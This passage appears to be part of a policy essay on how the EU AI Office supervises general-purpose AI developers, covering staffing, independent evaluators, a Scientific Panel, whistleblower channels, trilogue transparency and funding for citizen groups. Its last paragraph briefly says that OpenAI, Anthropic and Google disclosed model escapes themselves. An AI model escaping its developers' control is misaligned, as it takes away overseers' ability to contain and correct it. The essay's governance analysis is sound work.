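More technical staff would make the AI Office less dependent on developers' explanations. The 2026 omnibus requires the Commission to give the office enough staff and money, according to the European Parliament. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The two units would have about 111 if the Commission filled all the posts it expects in 2027, though the figures may not cover the same jobs. More staff alone is not enough, since Ireland's data protection authority grew a great deal and still produced lenient draft decisions.

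Another weakness is that developers judge their own models. Independent evaluators address this, and they help most if the developer doesn't choose them. When a company picks and pays its own auditor, as under the DSA, the auditor has a reason not to upset the company. The AI Office can appoint its own experts instead, and the EU could charge developers a fee to cover the cost, as it charges platforms for DSA supervision.

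A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which lets the Office demand information or evaluate the model (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). Panel members publish declarations of interest. Many good evaluators in such a small field will have worked with developers, so disclosure is more practical than a ban on past ties. Employees may know about problems that no evaluator thinks to test for, and the Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers.

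Publishing trilogue documents during negotiations would help groups that lack contacts in Brussels. It could affect the data omnibus, which has not yet reached trilogue. It would not change how the Commission applies the current frontier rules, because developers now discuss those with the AI Office in compliance dialogues. The nearest equivalent would be for the Office to publish a list of these dialogues and any new interpretation of the law that results, without details that could help an attacker.

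Public funding for citizen groups would help most in technical committees, where a specialist may have to attend meetings for years. The EU already pays a few organisations, such as the consumer group ANEC, to take part in standard-setting, and could expand that funding. But conservative members of Parliament have attacked the Commission's grants to environmental groups, and a group that fears losing its grant may hesitate to criticise the Commission. Long-term grants from an independent body would reduce that risk.

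The case for keeping companies closely involved is strong. Developers know how they trained a model, which safeguards failed and how the model behaved before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed escapes themselves, and if the Commission treated every disclosure as grounds for a fine, it would probably receive fewer. Companies that build products on these models also have useful knowledge, and their interests often differ from the developers', as Spotify's did from Apple's. But the company supplying the facts may be the only one able to check them. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking for raw test results as well as the developer's conclusions, and by having its own experts repeat a sample of the tests.
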